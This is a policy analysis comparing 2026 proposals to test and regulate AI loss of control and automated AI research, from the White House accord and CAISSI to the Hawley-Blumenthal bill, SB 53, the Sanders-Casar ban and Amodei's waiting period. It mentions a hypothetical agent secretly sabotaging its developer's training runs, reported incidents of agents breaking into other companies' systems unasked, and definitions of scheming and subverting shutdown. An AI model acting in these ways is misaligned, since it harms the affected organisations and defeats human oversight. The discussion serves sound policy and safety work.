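On the day of the renaming, Trump and a group of technology executives signed a voluntary accord at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk among the signatories. They agreed to implement "robust internal controls", have an independent external auditor assess them, and set up a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports.

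The companies also promised to work to prevent their AI tools from hacking or accessing systems "in unintended ways", as The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports. The auditors would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intend. This wording covers loss of control better than the executive order's does. If an auditor found that a research agent was secretly sabotaging its developer's training runs, the accord would cover the finding even without a malicious user or a high cyber score.

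An obedient agent that made research five times as fast would pass the same audit, because it would be working as intended. Auditors under the accord also check each company's controls, which is different from measuring what a model can do, and they report to a committee of that company's board. The published terms do not promise the government access to models or test results.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it. In early October he announced a Super Intelligence Force, led by four senior officials, to coordinate federal policy. By November 8 the administration had still not explained how it would monitor the companies' compliance. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of the agreed steps or had promised to. The accord leaves open the possibility of making the steps law later, and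 Trump has commissioned a report on AI risks from his science advisers, who could choose to cover AI R&D.

### Whether "general SI capabilities" includes AI research

CAISSI's work still covers more than cyber testing. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* page, updated the day after the renaming, lists assessing "general SI capabilities and their national security consequences" as part of the Frontier Assessment team's work. The team also studies how American and foreign capabilities may evolve, and works with leading developers on pre-release tests.

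AI R&D fits this description well. Capabilities evolve partly because AI systems help to improve them, so a team forecasting their progress has good reason to measure that help. The word "consequences" is also broader than "misuse" or even "risks". If automated research let a company develop models faster than anyone could supervise them, that would have consequences for national security even if nobody had bad intentions.

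Other work on the page could help test AI systems' ability to do AI research and development. The Applied Systems team studies how much AI raises productivity across a range of tasks, and could run a study with AI researchers as subjects. The Frontier Assessment team develops ways to measure partial progress on hard agent tasks, which would help evaluate agents on long research projects that they rarely finish.

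However, the page is a recruitment notice that describes what teams do and does not require the center to test for AI R&D. The center's formal mission, on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still contains Lutnick's 2025 instruction to focus on "demonstrable risks" when evaluating threats to national security. A separate instruction to assess American and adversary systems, which also remains from 2025, would give staff a stronger basis for such tests.

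There is no public evidence that the center has used this latitude to test models' ability to do AI R&D. Neither page mentions automated research, self-improvement or loss of control. The GLM-5.2 assessment, the center's most detailed report since the order, covers cyber, software engineering, science and mathematics, but includes no task in which an agent trains or improves a model. The center's home page still featured it as news in late November.

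Unpublished tests remain possible, since the Frontier Assessment team writes briefings and memos for officials. But research tasks take a lot of computing power and staff time, and none of the center's six teams was hiring that autumn.

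## 2025 and 2026: whether the law should name loss of control

American officials who wanted to test AI R&D have had to do so under broad phrases such as "system autonomy" or "general SI capabilities". Since 2025, several lawmakers, the head of an AI company and a British prime minister have proposed naming the danger directly, but they disagree about what to name. Some of their texts describe a system that misbehaves, while others describe a system that is good at AI research or a company that lets such systems build their successors. The choice matters most for an agent that never misbehaves but speeds up its developer's research so much that people can't supervise it.

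### Hawley and Blumenthal's testing program

On September 29, 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would create a testing program in the Energy Department. The bill, U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would apply to systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as in Biden's 2023 order.

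The testers would collect data on the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents". These include weaponization by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, and serious damage to civil liberties, competition and labor markets. They also include "scheming behavior", which means deceiving a system's designers or operators, and a "loss-of-control scenario". The second term applies if a system does any one of the following:

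- acts against its instructions or programming
- departs from rules its designers or operators have set
- changes its operating rules or safety constraints without authorization
- operates beyond the scope people intended
- pursues goals that people did not intend
- subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms
- otherwise behaves unpredictably in a way that harms humanity

Only the last item requires harm. A chatbot that answers in French after its operator told it to use English has acted against its instructions, so it meets the definition. Read literally, the bill would require testers to report that nearly every existing model is almost certain to cause a loss-of-control scenario. Yet an obedient research agent that made its developer's work five times as fast would meet none of the first six items, and would meet the last only if its behavior became unpredictable and harmful.

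Another provision covers AI R&D. Within 360 days, the Energy Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight and update it every year. The plan would have to analyze test results on several subjects, including self-replication and "automated AI development capabilities". Hawley and Blumenthal did not define that phrase, but unlike the clause in Biden's memorandum about building models with "such capabilities", it does not require malice or a dangerous second model. The provision implies a duty to test, since the Secretary could hardly analyze such results without running the tests.

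The bill would require developers to take part in the program and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Nobody could deploy an advanced system without complying, and the fine would be at least $1 million a day. But a developer that had cooperated fully could release a model that did badly on every test. The bill contains no approval step, although Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, described it as requiring "testing and approval before deployment". The developer would receive a formal report on the risks, and the department would recommend ways to contain them and draw up options for Congress, which could include nationalization.

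The bill also defines "deploy" as giving access to a system "outside the custody of the developer", so the ban on deployment would not stop a company from using a model in its own laboratory. The duty to cooperate starts earlier, when someone takes steps to begin training an advanced system for use in commerce, so the Secretary could ask for a model's weights months before its release. A company might argue that a model it never meant to sell was not for use in commerce.

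Chemical Facility Security News' *S 2938 Introduced* (2025) argues that the bill's information demands and penalties would amount to regulation in practice, even though the bill gives the department no power to regulate. It also notes that the bill provides no new funding. A department that must test every frontier model without money for the work might well rely on the cheapest tests rather than AI R&D tests, which are expensive.

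The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee on the day of its introduction, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists no later action.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found a similar weakness in a proposed framework that would make a CAISI evaluation mandatory before release. Under the framework, CAISI could not block a model, and developers could release one if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement would bind companies only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. The deadline would probably lead CAISI to drop AI R&D tests first, because an agent may need hours for a single attempt at a research task.

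### California's law and Sherman's bill

California already has a law that mentions loss of control. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on the day Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill, and the California law took effect in January 2026. It addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The listed routes to such an incident include a model evading the control of its developer or user, helping with weapons of mass destruction, or committing cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight.

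SB 53 does not name automated AI research or self-improvement, and it does not require the state to test anything. Large developers must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model they use internally gets around their oversight. They must also report serious safety incidents and, normally every three months, send the state's emergency services office a summary of their assessments of risk from internal use. A high AI R&D score has no legal consequence unless the developer's published framework attaches one. But developers must assess internal use in the months before release, when a research agent may already be helping to build the next model.

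Representative Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, has proposed a bill that covers only AI systems with aims of their own. According to his office's *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, the bill concerns the possibility that AI becomes a "creature" with its own objectives, not AI as a tool in human hands. Neither this bill nor a law about misuse would clearly apply to an obedient research agent, which has no malicious user and no aims of its own.

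### Banning the ability to do AI research

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as either a system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks or one that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

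The bill would also ban systems that are not superintelligent but have a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. There are six of these, according to Del Schlangen's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (Reason, 2026). The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include the ability to deceive people, to modify the system's own functions, and to help design weapons of mass destruction, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them, inside a company or outside it.

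This proposal covers research agents that follow instructions more clearly than any other American proposal does. It applies regardless of who uses the agent, whether the agent follows instructions, or whether its developer ever plans to release it.

The terms "automate" and "greatly accelerate" are difficult to apply because the bill attaches no numbers to them. Schlangen thinks it is debatable whether the doubled pace that METR estimated at Anthropic counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but points out that "automate" has no such qualifier. When Sanders and Casar announced the bill, they said that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI". By their account, the bill would outlaw systems that the leading companies already use. That may not trouble the sponsors, who also want to pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written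 safety rules.

The department would monitor frontier systems at every stage for dangerous capabilities. Companies would submit plans before developing a system and need approval before deploying it to the public. If the department found a dangerous capability, it would supervise the capability's removal. Removal makes sense for an ability such as resisting shutdown, which customers do not want. But a developer that removed a model's ability to do AI research would probably have to remove much of its skill in programming and mathematics too.

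People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". According to Schlangen, the criminal penalties also cover reckless violations. Penalties this severe could discourage testing, because a high score on a good AI R&D test would be evidence of the company's own crime. A company might prefer an easy test or none, although a prosecutor could call that reckless. The bill would therefore depend much more on the department's monitoring than on what companies chose to report.

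Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, but Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), Steven Cohen of Columbia University predicted that the Trump administration would veto whatever they passed, while Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought some Republicans might now cooperate. Pending bills lapse when a Congress ends, so Hawley, Blumenthal, Sanders and Casar would all have to reintroduce their bills.

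### Casar's narrower ban

On November 6, the day after METR published its estimate, Casar posted "Ban RSI" on X. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. In an interview released on November 11, he called a "skinny bill" against it a priority for the new Congress and said he thought it might win Republican votes. He has not published the bill's text. When the interviewer asked how a ban would work, he pointed to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Schlangen notes that the act uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it.

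A short bill banning recursive self-improvement (RSI) would consist mostly of its definition of RSI. If RSI means that AI builds its successor with no human involvement, a company could comply by having one engineer approve each training run. Anthropic reported in September that Claude led 26% of its AI research but did none of it fully autonomously, so this would be legal under that definition, and it might remain legal if Claude led 95%. Defining RSI as any use of AI to build better AI would extend the ban to a programmer who accepts a suggested line of code. A workable bill would need a limit between these two definitions, such as a maximum share of research decisions that AI may make, and inspectors inside the company who could check it.

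### Amodei's speed limit

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed limiting when a company may use a model for research, a rule that is easier to check. He had already named automated R&D in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wanted mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated R&D.

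Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, sets out five principles for legislation. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organizations would then test the model for risks related to "biology, cybersecurity, loss of control", and other threats to national security. The government could use a defined administrative process to block a model's release or its internal training or use. Evaluators with access much like an employee's would work inside each company.

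The November list of tests, as Stanton quotes it, omits automated R&D, but a separate rule now covers it. Developers could not use a new model with "significantly greater capabilities" to help improve future models until a waiting period had passed. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day period, which exempts safety and security research.

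A rough calculation suggests how much this would slow a company down. Suppose it finishes a much better model every 180 days, and each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the previous one did. During the wait, researchers keep using the previous model. With a 14-day wait, their average speed over the 180 days is (14 × 1 + 166 × 1.5)/180, or about 1.46, which is 3% below the 1.5 they would have had without a wait. A 60-day wait would lower their speed by 11%, and a 90-day wait by 17%. If new models came every 90 days instead, a 90-day wait would keep researchers one model behind all the time and lower their speed by a third. The rule would therefore slow research more as progress sped up, which is when the government would most want it to.

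The wait would give testers time to examine a model before it helped build another, something the 30-day access period in Trump's June order does not guarantee. But the wait would end on schedule whatever the testers found, so a bad result would have an effect only if the government used its power to block. Somebody would also have to decide which models had "significantly greater capabilities". Amodei's last principle would go further and stop companies from training or deploying more capable models without matching gains in safety and security.

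None of this has become a bill yet. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a cold reception outside Anthropic for Amodei's call for regulation. Campaigners want faster action, and in September *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026) had called for immediate limits on the use of recursive self-improvement. Amodei rejects a general pause as neither feasible nor desirable.

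### The Manchester Compact

On the day Amodei published his plan, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned of "systems that could build themselves without human control" and called this recursive self-improvement. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and will use it to seek a "Manchester Compact".

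UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails for the compact:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, kept away from people who would misuse it.

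The first guardrail describes control in plain words, and even an obedient agent could breach it if research moved too fast for anyone to notice a fault. But self-improvement appears only in Burnham's reasons for the compact, and the guardrails do not name a test or attach a consequence to a result. More detail may come from the UK AI Security Institute, which is due to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. Any binding version would need American agreement, and Trump told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

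### Arguments for leaving the risk unnamed

Few people campaign for a law that omits loss of control. The case for omitting it comes mostly from officials who set up useful tests without mentioning it, and from critics of the bills that mention it.

One reason is political. Senators from both parties wrote to the White House about its AI testing in 2026, and they could all support evaluation without agreeing on whether AI might escape human control. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who wants Congress to confront superintelligence, gave Sanders and Casar credit for their bill but told reporters that a "more measured approach" was needed.

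However, some Republicans seem willing to name the risk. Hawley put the words "loss-of-control scenario" in his bill. Senator Jim Banks of Indiana wrote a letter asking federal agencies to evaluate systems capable of improving themselves without human oversight, according to LeoDex's *Senator Banks urges Trump administration to evaluate autonomous AI systems*. In the letter, he also backed Trump's June order and asked for voluntary testing. The resistance may therefore be more to bans and compulsory rules than to the words. Inside the Trump administration, the words probably do matter, since Commerce Secretary Lutnick told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable" risks.

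A second reason is that officials can measure a skill without settling a disputed forecast. The American and British institutes could test Claude 3.5 Sonnet on machine learning in 2024 without taking a view on whether automated research would lead to an intelligence explosion. Schlangen's complaint that the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would ban systems for what they could do, before they do harm, does not apply to a duty to measure.

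The last argument is that one test can serve several purposes, which helps it survive a change of government. A trade official, a cyber analyst and someone worried about loss of control can all use the same AI R&D score. CAISI's general capability tests survived Lutnick's change of mission in this way. But the 2024 machine learning tasks dropped out of its published work, because the center did not need them to rank countries and no instruction required it to keep a test useful mainly for spotting automated research.

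### Arguments for naming it

Staff have to carry out a duty that the law names, whereas Biden's memorandum let the US institute decide whether the pace of research was a risk at all. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly argues that the enforceability of the framework that mandates CAISI evaluation depends on defining its terms precisely.

Once a law names a risk, lawmakers can also attach a threshold and a response to it. Amodei argues that companies cannot supply these themselves, because "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. Casar objects that voluntary commitments let each company choose how much risk to take, which he says no other industry may do. But the Hawley-Blumenthal bill names the risk, defines it at length and still leaves a developer free to release the model. The European Code of Practice also names the risk and requires a decision,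 although companies set their own tiers.

If the law doesn't name loss of control, officials may also treat a worrying result as good news. Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was far ahead of China. An adviser who told him that an American model had begun to automate AI research would be giving him the news he wanted. A law that listed this ability as a possible cause of loss of control would not change his mind, but it would require the adviser to report the danger as well as the lead over China.

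A later president can easily undo an order or a memorandum. Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum even though it named system autonomy, so naming a risk does little by itself to keep a policy in place. An act of Congress is harder to undo because only another act can repeal it. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would also require a joint resolution of Congress before the Energy Secretary could change which systems it covers. The law would still expire after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and an administration that disliked the program could leave it understaffed in the meantime.

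### Whether the danger is too speculative for law

Some researchers doubt that legislators should write rules about self-improving AI. Responding to Anthropic's warnings in the summer of 2026, Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wrote that the big AI companies were all jumping on the "hype train" of recursive self-improvement. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* adds that the company called for a pause days after confidentially filing to go public. To skeptics, such warnings can look like a way to direct regulators' attention while the company keeps developing AI rapidly.

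This objection rests on more than suspicion of motives. Nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, and the evidence on whether one is possible is mixed. A law based on a mistaken forecast could delay medical research and other benefits for nothing. It could also protect today's largest companies, which can afford to comply.

The British institute puts the burden of proof on those who say people will keep control of AI. In a letter to Burnham dated November 29, its director Henry de Zoete and research director Nate Burnikell wrote that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, also quotes their view that no reliable evidence shows current safety techniques will work on more capable systems. They argue that developers are building such systems, with growing help from AI,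 before anyone can show that people will keep control, though they do not claim that people will lose it. De Zoete and Burnikell have no AI model to sell, which makes their warning harder to dismiss as marketing, although their institute gains importance if ministers believe it.

Small losses of control have also already happened. In July 2026, agents broke into other companies' computer systems without anyone asking them to. These incidents justify asking what a research agent does when nobody is watching it closely, though they do not show that automated research leads to catastrophe.

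Supporters of the Hawley-Blumenthal bill can reply that uncertainty is a reason to test. MacKenzie writes in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation* that the program is meant to produce empirical data to guide federal oversight. If the warnings are exaggerated, years of good tests should make that clearer, and Congress could let the program expire.

The strength of the objection therefore depends on what a law would do. A ban with prison sentences needs good evidence that the danger is real, because a mistake would do great harm. A testing duty is far less burdensome, so a much smaller chance of disaster can justify it. But a test prevents nothing by itself. Somebody must have the power to act on the result, and using that power will revive the same argument about evidence with much more at stake.

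### One model under five sets of rules

Suppose an American company finishes training a model in February, lets its own researchers use it immediately, and plans to release it publicly in June. The model matches the best human experts on a good set of machine learning engineering tasks. It obeys instructions and shows no sign of scheming. It falls below the government's classified cyber threshold, perhaps because the company left most hacking material out of its training data. The table shows how five authorities would apply to the model if the company had signed the European Code and Congress had passed the Hawley-Blumenthal bill.

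| Authority | What it permits | What it requires | What the result triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's 2024 memorandum (rescinded June 2026) | AI R&D tests, if the company agrees | Tests of at least two frontier models, including for the ability to build other dangerous models | A warning to the company if someone could use the model to do serious harm; otherwise, perhaps a line in the yearly report to the President |
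| CAISI's 2025 mission | AI R&D tests by agreement, as part of assessing American capabilities | An assessment of American and foreign systems, with no set AI R&D test | Nothing; the score may count as an American lead |
| Executive Order 14409 | Cyber tests, and perhaps a test of building hacking models | Nothing from the company | Nothing, because the model is below the threshold |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Commission requests for test results and access to the model | The company must test the model and consider automated research as a source of lost control | A decision on whether the risk is acceptable, a report to the AI Office, and safety measures if it is not |
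| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Classified government tests, including of automated AI development | The company must take part and hand over the model on request | A report to the company and an analysis for Congress; the company may still release the model |

All five allow someone to examine the model, though Executive Order 14409 does so only if "cyber capabilities" includes building hacking tools. They differ much more in what happens next. An American tester working under the memorandum or CAISI's mission could have found and recorded that the model matched the best human engineers, and would have had no further duty to stop or slow anything. Under the European rules, the company would have to explain why it was safe to go ahead. It could answer that its engineers still chose the experiments and could shut the model down, and the Commission could then ask for evidence.

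The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would raise the question of whether the company may possess the model at all. The company's lawyers could argue that engineering is only the middle of the research cycle, and that a model does not automate "the process" of AI research if people still choose the ideas. A prosecutor could answer that the model greatly accelerates that process, and a jury might then have to decide how large a speed-up counts as "greatly".

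Amodei's plan would affect the company before June. Testers could examine the model from February, and the government could block its internal use if they found an unacceptable risk. If the model counted as significantly more capable than the company's earlier models, a 90-day wait would keep it out of most capability research until May, even if testers found no such risk.

If the company cancelled the June release and kept the model as a private research tool, the European duties tied to placing a model on the market would not begin. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would apply only if the government could show that the company had trained the model for use in commerce. SB 53 would still require a large developer to report on the catastrophic risks of using the model internally. Amodei's rules and the Sanders-Casar ban would apply as before, because neither depends on a release.
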